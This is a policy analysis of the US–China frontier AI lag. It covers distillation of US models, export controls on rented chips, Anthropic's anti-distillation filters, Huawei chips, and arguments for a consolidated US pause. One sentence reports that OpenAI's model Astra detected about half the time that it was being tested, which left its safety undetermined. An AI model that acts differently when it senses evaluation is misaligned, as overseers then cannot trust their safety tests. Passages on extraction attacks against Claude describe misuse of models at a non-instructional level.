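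In September 2026 Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Alibaba collected 151 million of them over three months, seeking answers about software engineering and long tasks. The total was 11 times the total in the earlier report, though Anthropic may also have become better at detecting the campaigns.

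That is a lot of data for the later stages of training. Epoch AI estimated that MiniMax could have obtained 100 billion tokens from its exchanges, compared with the roughly 4 billion needed to distil R1. If Alibaba's exchanges were as long as MiniMax's, they came to over a trillion tokens, which is still only a few percent of the 33 trillion DeepSeek used to train V4 Pro.

Anthropic could count requests, but it couldn't see what the companies did with the answers. It also competes with the companies it accuses and wants Congress to make industrial-scale distillation illegal. The evidence against DeepSeek's early models is also disputed. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, a report from the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, quotes a House committee's view that DeepSeek "highly likely" distilled OpenAI's models to make V3 and R1. The institute adds that DeepSeek's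 model often identified itself as ChatGPT. But a model could learn to do this from ordinary web pages, and DeepSeek said the pages used to train V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

Several leading Chinese labs deny that distillation was behind their progress, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied that it trained K3 on distilled data, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026).

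Chinese officials and academics have mostly defended the practice instead of denying it. When the US Commerce Department raised the issue in July, Chinese officials called distillation a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but promised nothing specific. This account comes from a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) also describes distillation as a widely accepted industry technique.

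Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found companies and universities using US models to produce training data. Some companies sold software to automate the process. Much of this work was for small models that do particular jobs cheaply, so the review shows that the practice is common in China but not how much it helped the leading labs.

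ByteDance has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. *The Imitation Trap*, an article in the newsletter AI Under Heaven, cites two explanations from the press. One is that ByteDance wanted to avoid angering the White House. The other is that its founder, Zhang Yiming, thought copying Claude could help a company catch up but would make it hard to move ahead.

### How far copying can take a lab

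Epoch AI found that the compute saved by distillation varied greatly with the test. Qwen models distilled from R1 reached scores on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, that would otherwise have taken several times as much pre-training compute. On MATH, a set of competition problems, their scores would have taken at least a hundred times as much. Such a large difference suggests that neither test is a good guide to general ability.

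Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of the method, so Epoch treats a factor of six as the upper limit on distillation's contribution. In the formula, a factor of six equals about eight months and a factor of two about three, so IFP's figure of 6.5 months is towards the top of that range. Epoch tentatively guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold but doesn't close it.

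Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington gives a similar estimate. The Hindustan Times article puts the present gap at three to six months and reports his view that it could almost double without distillation. According to the article, the effect could be this large partly because US companies now use more than half of their computing resources for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A Chinese lab that trains on the resulting models' answers gets some of the benefit without doing all the trial and error itself.

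Some researchers think these estimates are too high. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) is an essay by a critic of the idea that Chinese progress depends on US models. It accepts that US models' answers give a new model a very good start in reasoning, but argues that they are far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the benefits as uneven. A lab with no training set-up for a particular skill can improve quickly by copying the leader. But much distillation involves using a model to process and clean existing data, which several companies' models can do.

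*The Reaction of Financial Markets* raises a more basic problem with imitation, which works badly on long tasks. A student model that sees only a teacher's successful work doesn't learn to recover from its own mistakes. If it goes wrong at 1% of steps and can never recover, it will finish a 10-step task 90% of the time but a 100-step task only 37% of the time. This could help explain why GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro lagged further on AISI's long simulated attacks than on its short tasks.

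The problem is less serious if the student model can also practise. ChinaTalk points out that when a US model edits files or runs tests for a customer, the customer sees each action even if the model's reasoning is hidden. A Chinese lab can train its model on those actions, then improve it through reinforcement learning, using tests to check whether its code works. Moonshot nearly matched the US level in everyday coding, which is consistent with this explanation.

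Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, thought K3's results were "impossible to explain through distillation alone". Epoch expects that any lab that wants strong reasoning models will need to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning. Distillation therefore probably makes Chinese labs' training much more productive, but only if they already have good researchers and a fair amount of compute. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) urged policymakers to establish how much distillation contributes before restricting it.

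### How ideas spread from the leaders

Followers benefit from the leaders' work even if they never copy a model. ChinaTalk prefers to call this "drafting", after the way a cyclist rides close behind another to face less wind. US labs pay high prices for new datasets and for the environments in which models practise tasks during reinforcement learning. Suppliers often sell the same material to other customers months later for much less, so a lab that waits can spend the savings elsewhere. ChinaTalk therefore suspects that the total benefit of following is somewhat more than 6.5 months.

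Methods spread too, through published papers, gossip and researchers who change jobs. Just knowing that something is possible can help. Epoch's example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team nearly reproduced within seven months of its release. After OpenAI introduced o1, several labs produced reasoning models within months. Epoch estimates that R1 used about a tenth of o1's training compute, though its figure for o1 is speculative.

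Epoch doubts that these spillovers can make up for a tenfold compute gap. Even a lab that understood a new method on the day a US model came out would need perhaps three months to train its own version, and US labs would keep improving in the meantime. Followers also have to work out which details matter. MiniMax and Z.ai use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could copy finished methods.

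ChinaTalk notes that Chinese efficiency gains also reach US labs. Chinese labs publish more of their methods and models than the leading US companies do, and a follower's discoveries narrow the gap only if they help the follower more than the leader. Distillation favors the followers because the leaders have no stronger model to copy.

### Whether scarcity made Chinese labs more inventive

A shortage of chips gives a lab a strong reason to use them efficiently. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes the controls as raising the cost and uncertainty of AI development in China, and DeepSeek's use of H800s as an adjustment to them. Anika Somaia, who works at Google DeepMind, goes further. She says Moonshot built Mooncake, the in-house platform that runs its Kimi models for users, precisely because it had too few chips, and that "a small lab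 with taste" can reduce the compute needed for a frontier model. Patel also thought Moonshot's small, very talented team had made up for much of its compute deficit.

Epoch suggests that scarcity could also help by making labs more willing to try untested designs, since a failed experiment loses less money in a small training run than in a huge one. Frontier labs, with more to lose, may keep to methods they trust. AI Under Heaven credits Chinese labs with leading the world in research on model efficiency, citing the compressed memory that DeepSeek introduced with V2.

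But finding new methods also takes compute. AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, partly because a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Some methods, such as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, also save more compute as models grow, so they help the biggest labs most. The transformer came from Google, and Epoch also credits OpenAI and Google with the first reasoning models and the work on *scaling laws*, which predict how models improve with compute.

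US labs can also pay more for talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn roughly twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Epoch therefore thinks labs with plenty of compute are more likely to improve their methods faster.

Moonshot claimed a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency for K3 over K2, which it had released a year earlier. That is less than the fourfold yearly gain usual in the industry, although the two figures may not measure quite the same thing.

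Scarcity can also encourage copying. A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven that shortages of chips and good training data had led some Chinese labs to distil Claude instead of building their own infrastructure, "just to be fast". The controls may therefore have pushed Chinese labs towards both efficiency and imitation. Ingenuity helps explain how DeepSeek and Moonshot kept up with so few chips, but there is little evidence that the shortage made them improve faster than US labs.

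### The lag without export controls

Whether Chinese labs would have been closer without the controls depends on how many more chips they would have bought. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that Chinese firms pay about 60% more for compute. If the controls caused all of that difference, the same budgets would have bought 1.6 times as much compute without them. IFP's ratio would then have been 10 instead of 16, and the expected lead just under 11 months instead of 13. The lag would have been about two months shorter if distillation still cut the lead by 6.5 months, or about one month shorter if it still cut the lead in half.

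Without the controls, however, Chinese companies might also have spent more. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan blamed both export controls and limited capital for Chinese labs' shortage of compute, especially at startups. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours, so many of them could not have bought chips on the American scale. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have other large businesses that could pay for the chips. The formula implies that the lag would have almost disappeared if Chinese labs had quadrupled their compute.

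Extra chip sales to China could also have slowed US labs, because while chips are scarce, any sold to China are unavailable to American customers. 80,000 Hours notes that US companies are short of chips too, and that Amazon doesn't expect to meet demand for computing power in 2026 or 2027.

The controls on chip-making equipment may have mattered more than the controls on chips. 80,000 Hours attributes the 50-fold difference in production largely to export controls, including the ban since 2019 on selling China the most advanced machines from the Dutch company ASML. Without the equipment controls, Chinese factories might have supplied many more of the chips that Chinese labs instead bought, smuggled or rented.

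*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) is more sceptical. It accepts that controls make compute harder and more expensive to get in the short term, but finds little current or historical evidence that the resulting performance gap will last. It cites DeepSeek's work on the H800 and the progress of Chinese memory and chip makers. But Chinese chips that nearly matched Nvidia's would not remove the shortage until factories could make enough of them.

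Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in restricting its competitors, partly credits the controls for the substantial US compute lead. The record of the lag doesn't show how much they contributed, because the longest lag came before the controls had much effect, Chinese labs kept their access to rented chips throughout, and Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 and H200. The controls may also have limited how widely China could use AI more than how good its best models were. Heim argued in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* that China could match US models on benchmarks while the United States kept a large advantage in total compute, which a country needs to use AI across its economy.

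Without the controls, the lag would probably have been at least a month or two shorter, and perhaps much shorter if China's largest companies had bought all the chips they could afford. To overtake the US labs, Chinese labs would still have needed better methods or more compute of their own, because distillation depends on a stronger model to copy.

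## October to December 2026: limits on rented chips and on distillation

Rented chips and outputs from US models had helped Chinese labs stay within months of the frontier, but both became harder to get in the last quarter of 2026. On 12 October, Anthropic reported that it had sharply reduced the distillation of its models. On 19 November, a BIS rule began to restrict the rental of advanced chips abroad. A week later, Reuters reported delays at Z.ai and Moonshot.

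### The November rule

BIS released the rule on 15 November as an *interim final rule*, which takes effect on publication and is open to public comment afterwards, in this case until January 2027. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". In its announcement, BIS called the chips "super intelligence" chips, using a term US agencies had begun to use for AI. Tom's Hardware links the timing to a scandal involving Nvidia and the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, which had drawn attention to chip rental in Asia.

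Earlier controls depended mainly on where a chip went and who bought it, but the new rule also depends on who the data centre's customers are. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers that contain them, to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP of computing power. According to National Law Review (2026), a legal news site, a company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so renting through a foreign subsidiary doesn't avoid the rule. The same applies to companies from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran.

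Chips already abroad can also need a licence. If a data centre starts renting more than the limit to Chinese companies, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, and the operator has to apply for a licence. Operators already above the limit when the rule came out have 90 days to get one. BIS guidance of 1 December gave the deadline as 17 February 2027, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. Many existing rentals could therefore continue into the new year, so the rule had little time to affect models released in 2026.

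The rule also allows some rentals. BIS decides on licence applications case by case, whereas in 2022 it said it would refuse most applications to export chips to China. Data centres need no licence to serve Chinese customers who use the chips only to rank or suggest products and content, provided that the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. That exception helps online shops and video apps, but it excludes any system that generates new content, including all language models.

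A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their intended use. BIS considers chips especially likely to leak to China from these countries. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds the United Arab Emirates to the list, with an exception for approved buyers. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that the four Southeast Asian countries had become some of the world's largest importers of AI chips in the early 2020s, far out of proportion to their economies.

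### What 12 million TPP allows

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit works out as

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

Under the new control, a data centre can rent up to 757 H100s in total to Chinese companies without a licence. The limit is on combined processing performance, so it allows fewer of the newer, more powerful chips. National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's B200s or 223 of its B300s would exceed it.

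DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. The cluster's total was about 32 million TPP, 2.7 times the limit. With 757 H800s, the most the limit allows, the same work would have taken about five months instead of two, assuming the chips ran equally efficiently. V4 Pro took roughly three times as much computation as V3, so training it on 757 H800s would have taken over a year, and the model would have been out of date by the time it was finished. The reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1 stayed below the limit, using only 512 chips at a time. The rule therefore restricts the initial training of large models much more than the later stages, at least at the scale of early 2025, but labs have greatly expanded those later stages since.

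A Chinese lab might try to rent just under the limit from each of several data centres. BIS adds together *linked* data centres, which are separate sites that share resources and workloads as a unified whole, and links over the internet count. This should catch a lab that spreads one training run over several sites. Whether it would catch a company that serves its users from several unconnected data centres is less clear, since those sites have little need to work together.

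The limit is strict by the standards of earlier US policy. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, would have rationed advanced chips across most of the world, but it let each customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce that rule, and the November rule formally repeals it.

The largest gap left in the text concerns data centres in the United States. Chips there have never been exported, so National Law Review concludes that the new control does not cover a Chinese company that rents them.

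### Doubts about legal authority and enforcement

BIS had told companies that its rules did not cover renting out computing power, because the provider doesn't send the customer any goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), another law firm's analysis, quotes this guidance and calls the new rule a significant exception to it. BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it power over cloud computing. Congress did not pass the bill, but BIS issued the rule anyway. WilmerHale concludes that it is unclear whether BIS has the authority for every part of the rule.

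A company challenging the rule could use both facts to argue that BIS would not have asked Congress for a power it already had. BIS has a reasonable reply, since the rule mostly regulates the supply and use of the chips, and the law already lets BIS restrict exports according to how the buyer will use them. BIS's reply is weakest for data centres that already have their chips and only continue renting them out. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which prohibition such a data centre would break by continuing without a licence.

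BIS also claims that some of the earlier rentals were illegal. Its October 2023 rule restricted chips exported "for an entity" with headquarters in China, and BIS now says this covered any data centre where a Chinese company used more than half of the computing power. It has invited companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls these claims significant but "contestable". If BIS is right, some of the rented computing power that kept Chinese labs close to the frontier was never legal, but nobody enforced the rule. Under BIS's reading, a small data centre that mainly serves one Chinese company could also need a licence today, even below 12 million TPP.

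Enforcement depends on what suppliers know about their customers' customers. BIS expects a chip seller to obtain the data centre's records of its customers and their owners. If the data centre refuses or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew about any forbidden use. This gives sellers a strong reason to ask, but the answers still come from the data centre, which earns money from the rental. Smugglers had already fooled physical inspections, according to the reports about DeepSeek's Blackwell chips. An inspector who sees a rack of chips in Malaysia also can't tell who is using them over the internet.

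BIS can also pressure governments. The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) reports that BIS will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tighter export rules. Such pressure can work, as Malaysia had already begun to require export permits for chips after an earlier American threat.

BIS described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that agencies were split over whether to issue it. BIS must still decide on licences and investigate violations. If BIS is reluctant, it could approve many applications or investigate few violations, and the rule would then have little effect.

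Companies reacted before BIS had decided any of the applications that existing operators must make. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, the Business Times article that carries the Reuters report on the delays. Moonshot reportedly dropped a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Data centres in the region by then had more computing power than they could rent out, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Tom's Hardware. All three reports suggest that companies expected the government to enforce the rule.

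Moonshot responded by looking for more chips to rent in Europe. The limit applies there too, but European data centres can buy chips without the country-wide licence that Malaysian ones now need. They need permission only if their Chinese customers exceed the limit, and BIS can enforce that rule only if it finds out that they have.

### Safeguards against distillation

In February 2026, Anthropic argued in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that distillation undermines export controls and that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original models' safeguards. By October, it had accused Z.ai of extracting hacking abilities from US models while developing GLM-5.3, which a US government assessment had found to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far.

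Anthropic's new safeguards mainly protect Claude's reasoning, which the model writes out before it answers. Distillers value the reasoning more than the answer because a student model can learn from it how to solve a problem. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes the three main measures. Anthropic limits how reasoning data can move between accounts. A two-stage automatic filter looks for requests designed to extract the reasoning. Anthropic also bans or limits accounts that keep trying, and since 24 September it has charged for some of the requests it blocks, which makes repeated attempts expensive.

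Anthropic says that distillers now obtain 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. By Epoch AI's estimates, MiniMax had obtained about 25 times as many tokens from Claude as a lab needs to distil R1. A tenfold reduction would still have left it with about 2.5 times what it needed, but a hundredfold reduction would have left it with only about a quarter. The comparison is rough because not all of MiniMax's tokens were reasoning tokens.

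*Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*, an article on the French technology site Clubic, points out that the figures come from Anthropic's internal evaluations. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so if some distillers have learned to avoid detection, the true reduction is smaller than reported. Anthropic also admits that it doesn't know how long the safeguards will work against new methods.

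More fundamentally, customers still see what a coding agent does when Anthropic hides its reasoning, and they can train another model on those actions. Hiding the reasoning therefore makes the data less valuable but still useful.

Anthropic says its safeguards have also turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic, and Clubic reports that several developers had to change their software to work with the new restrictions. According to Anthropic, the filter wrongly blocks fewer than one in 1,000 legitimate requests. The company has accepted these drawbacks so far, which suggests that it takes the problem seriously, but a competitor with fewer customers might be less willing to lose revenue.

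OpenAI has also reported disrupting an attempt to extract hidden reasoning from its models, and linked part of the attempt to people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper in July that K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. In that statement, Moonshot denied that distillation explains K3's performance, but did not deny using some distilled data.

If Anthropic and OpenAI succeed in blocking distillation, distillers can turn to other companies' models. One of Reuters' sources said that Moonshot had begun to distil Google's and Meta's models as data from Anthropic and OpenAI became harder to get, and that the latest releases had made those models worth copying. A Chinese lab can therefore keep most of the benefit of distillation as long as one US company near the frontier has models that are easy to copy. Anthropic says that effective protection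 requires action by the whole industry, including the cloud companies that offer its models.

### Late models at Z.ai and Moonshot

Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November. The model has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as GLM-5.3. Two people told Reuters that it was behind schedule, and one of them partly blamed the safeguards against distillation. Z.ai still hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the same person thought the new chip rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

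Moonshot has released a major model about every six months, most recently Kimi K3 in July. A person familiar with its operations said that the company expected that interval to grow to 12 months or more if it lost all access to chips abroad. In that case, Kimi K4 might appear around the middle of 2027 instead of January. Moonshot prefers to rent from foreign providers, and the person said that computing power available in China couldn't cover the shortfall.

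These reports are the first direct evidence, though weak, that US measures have slowed particular Chinese models. The sources are unnamed, and neither company had responded to Reuters when it published. People close to a Chinese lab may prefer to blame a late model on American restrictions rather than on the lab's own problems, and they may hope that reports of damage will weaken the rule. A source who supports the restrictions would have reason to exaggerate their success.

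The chip rule also can't explain why Z.ai missed its November date, because it took effect only on 19 November and gave existing operators another three months to get licences. The delay came either from the distillation safeguards or from the ordinary difficulties of training a model four times as large as Z.ai's last one. Moonshot's delay is a forecast that applies only if the company loses all its foreign chips, which depends on how many licences BIS grants.

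Z.ai did release a smaller update, GLM-5.4, on 23 November. It uses an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and Z.ai says a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion. If outside tests confirm this, Z.ai may be able to improve its models for a while without a much larger training run.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two measures to affect Chinese labs at different times. Safeguards against distillation make the later stages of training harder, so they should first slow the smaller updates between flagship models. Limits on rented chips affect the long initial training runs that new flagships need. The first few weeks don't fit this neatly, because GLM-5.4, built on an old base model, was released while GLM-5.5 was delayed, but a few weeks is too short to judge.

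A delay at one company would lengthen China's lag only if no other Chinese company took the lead. Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai set every Chinese record on Epoch's index from January to July 2026, and all three now face difficulties. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more than other Chinese developers on foreign data centres with advanced Nvidia chips.

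The formula for the expected US lead implies that the lead would grow by roughly three months if the rule halved the computing power available to Chinese labs. If the safeguards ended distillation completely, the Institute for Progress's estimate implies a further 6.5 months. Neither is likely to happen in full, because Chinese labs still have their own chips, may obtain licences and have started to copy other companies' models. Any effect of the rule would also take time to appear, because a lab that loses its rented chips in February 2027 would probably not have released its next large model until several months later.

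### The latest scores

At about the time of the Reuters report, Tom's Hardware reported that Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, and OpenAI, Google and Meta all had models in between. In September the best US model had scored 58 and the best Chinese one about 46, so the gap seems to have grown from 12 points to 18.

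The two gaps can't be compared directly because Artificial Analysis had changed its method again, adding tests on which Chinese models do worse, such as one that measures how often a model invents facts. The ranking is more informative than the points. In July, Kimi K3 was behind only models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and by late November Google and Meta had also overtaken Moonshot. The new tests could explain part of Moonshot's fall.

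The developers had trained these models before the November rule, so none of this can show the rule's effect. US companies had also just released several strong models in quick succession. According to Tom's Hardware, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, which is close to the average gap since 2023. Tom's Hardware also suggests the gap could grow to nine months but gives no source for that figure.

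### Whether Huawei's chips can fill the shortfall

Chinese labs that lose access to Nvidia chips abroad can turn to Huawei's Ascend chips at home. The table compares these chips with Nvidia's. TPP for the Huawei chips and Rubin is calculated from their advertised speeds, using BIS's method. The 910C data and the H100 and B200 memory figures come from Blablová and Rahman, and the 950DT and Rubin data come from Tom's Hardware.

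| Chip | Maker | Processing performance (TPP) | Memory (GB) | Memory speed (TB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | Nvidia | 15,832 | 80 | 3.3 |
| B200 (2024) | Nvidia | 36,000 | 192 | 8 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | about 12,000 | 128 | 3.2 |
| Ascend 950DT | Huawei | about 8,000 | 144 | 4 |
| Rubin R200 | Nvidia | about 140,000 | 288 | 19 to 22 |

Huawei had not yet released the Ascend 950DT when Tom's Hardware described it. The chip has about half the processing performance of the H100 and slightly faster memory. It would take about 4,000 of them to match V3's training cluster, and four or five to match a single B200. Nvidia's Rubin has about 17 times the processing performance of the 950DT, but that figure relies on 4-bit arithmetic, which is less precise than the 8-bit arithmetic DeepSeek used for most of V3's training.

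A company can make up for slow chips by using more of them, if it can get them and connect them well. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) identified production as the main obstacle. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024, when Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China, and it aimed for 400,000 Ascend chips in 2025. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes most of Huawei's chips, reportedly had to discard more than half of its output as faulty because it can't buy the best equipment, while TSMC discarded about a tenth. These figures are from July 2025, and Huawei has probably increased production since. But the November rule also makes it harder for Chinese companies to have their designs made in foreign factories, so they will depend even more on SMIC.

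Software is the other obstacle. Nvidia's CUDA, the software that developers use to program its chips, came out twelve years before Huawei's equivalent, CANN. Developers complained that CANN was unstable and poorly documented, and Huawei sent its own engineers to large customers to help them move their training code. A crash during a long training run wastes time on thousands of chips, so reliability matters more for training than for answering users' questions. Blablová and Rahman examined 130 notable Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that developers had trained over 90% of them on Western chips.

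Many Chinese companies have therefore run their finished models on Huawei chips and kept their Nvidia chips for training. This is probably the quickest way to replace some of the rented computing power, because a lab can train on the Nvidia chips it frees without first having to make long training runs work on Ascend. But it works only for companies that own enough Nvidia chips. Moonshot, which rents its training chips mainly abroad, has fewer options, and one of Reuters' sources said the company planned to approach Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors.

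Triolo called 2027 "a critical year" for whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers. DeepSeek and Z.ai have been working with Huawei on such runs and should have an advantage over labs that start now. Huawei has so far claimed only a part in training the smaller version of V4, and a flagship model trained entirely on Chinese chips would be much stronger evidence that Chinese systems can sustain these runs.

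Blablová and Rahman expected China to stay at least one generation behind in chips, and at a substantial disadvantage in computing power until the end of the decade, but they didn't think this would stop Chinese labs from training frontier models at a higher cost. Chan expects the gap with the leading US models to widen in the near term, but thinks moving to Chinese chips could eventually make the industry less vulnerable to foreign restrictions. In that case, the rule would gain the United States time now but leave it with less influence over Chinese AI later.

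## What the lag means for a US or allied consolidation of frontier AI

The value of merging US projects depends partly on how many Chinese developers would reach the same level, and how soon. The lag has averaged seven months since 2023, which is long enough for a serious round of safety testing but shorter than some proposed pauses. However, Chinese labs owe part of their speed to US models, and a US pause would leave them less to copy.

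### The case for fewer projects

US companies find it hard to slow down alone, because holding back a model for testing gives rivals a chance to win their customers, investors and researchers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing no matter what the others do, although all would be better off if everyone slowed down.

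In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". *Pacing* means choosing how fast the most capable systems advance, which can include slowing them down. The letter, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says that every company and country faces "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing.

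OpenAI has shown limited restraint. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* reports that the company paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that Astra was extremely good at hacking. But about half the time Astra detected that it was being tested, and OpenAI released it even though the testers had told the company they couldn't determine whether it was safe. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has also said that the company might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar ones.

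A merged project would have no domestic rival to fear, and it would replace several critical attempts with one. If each of *n* projects has the same independent chance *p* of an irreversible failure, the chance that at least one fails is

risk = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The table uses a 10% chance per project, which is only an illustration.

| Chinese projects that also reach the level | Risk with three US projects | Risk with one merged US project |
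|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 10% |
| 1 | 34% | 19% |
| 3 | 47% | 34% |
| 7 | 65% | 57% |

The merger cuts the risk by 17 percentage points if there are no Chinese projects and by 8 if there are seven, so projects outside the merger reduce its benefit but don't eliminate it.

The formula treats failures as independent, but they may not be. If every developer used the same flawed training method, the chance of a failure could be almost as high with one project as with ten, and merging them would do little to reduce the risk. But a merged project could also take more time and so make each attempt safer, a benefit the table leaves out.

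Consolidation also has drawbacks. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues explain that the Institute for Progress (IFP) wants policymakers to avoid new regulatory powers that could concentrate power in a few companies, and to avoid systematically disadvantaging the more cautious labs and countries. A US-only merger could conflict with both aims, since it would create one very powerful project and slow down only the country that had agreed to be careful.

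An allied consolidation would add few frontier developers to a US-only one, because every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from a company that Epoch counts as American. Allies would mainly contribute their control over chip-making machines, chip factories and memory. Their governments could also stop companies from moving a frontier project abroad to escape US rules.

### The labs outside the arrangement

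Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* names seven important Chinese developers. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are large technology companies, while DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai are smaller AI labs. Xiaomi belongs on the list too, since its MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored highest among Chinese models on the Artificial Analysis index in September 2026.

Fewer developers, five in all, were at or near the Chinese front. Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai had each set Chinese records on Epoch's index in 2026, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi had each led on another measure. A US project that needed time would therefore gain little from a delay at any one of the five.

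The number of competing Chinese labs may fall. According to IFP figures cited by Mint, remote access supplies nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips another fifth. The November rule on rented chips threatens that remote access. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are thought to have large stocks of Nvidia chips and will get priority for the best Chinese ones. The four smaller labs are unprofitable and need to keep releasing new models to attract investors. Ivan Su of Morningstar, a financial services firm, told Mint that for them "stalling out is an existential risk".

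Fewer Chinese labs would mean fewer attempts, but might not lengthen the lag. If the surviving labs hired the failed labs' researchers and took over their chips, the best Chinese project could become stronger. The AI Futures Project argued in an earlier analysis that a country's position depends on how much compute it concentrates in a single project, rather than on its total. It estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China had 15%. But Google, probably the US company with the most compute, had only about 15% of the world total, and DeepSeek had barely 1%.

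In that group's scenario, China pools 10% of the world's compute in one national project, and the leading US company has 15–20%. The US company then has only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the Chinese project, which the group's formula converts into an expected US lead of two to three months. If the United States also merged its projects and pooled half of its share of the world's compute, the ratio would be 3.75 and the expected lead about six months. These shares are out of date, but they show why a US merger could help even people who care only about staying ahead. They also show a danger in provoking China to merge its own projects.

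### A twelve-month pause

Suppose the United States merges its frontier projects, and the merged project trains a model so capable that its managers want more testing before going further. They keep the model inside the laboratory and pause development for 12 months, while Chinese developers continue.

If Chinese developers keep their usual pace, the first of them will reach the US project's level after seven months, when the project still has five months of testing left. Adding ChinaTalk's two-month allowance for unreleased models raises the lag to nine months, which is still three months before the testing ends.

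Both figures assume that Chinese labs can copy as much as before. ChinaTalk estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't copy at all, which is in line with IFP's figure for the effect of compute alone. If the pause left them nothing to copy, the US project could finish its tests just before they caught up.

| Length of the US pause | First outsider after 7 months | First outsider after 9 months | First outsider after 13–14 months |
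|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 month after the end | 3 months after the end | 7–8 months after the end |
| 12 months | 5 months before the end | 3 months before the end | 1–2 months after the end |
| 18 months | 11 months before the end | 9 months before the end | 4–5 months before the end |
| 24 months | 17 months before the end | 15 months before the end | 10–11 months before the end |

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asked for an extra year or two. On these figures, the United States could take one extra year by itself without being overtaken only if Chinese labs lost most of what they gain from following US labs. To take two, it would first have to lengthen its lead or persuade China to slow down as well.

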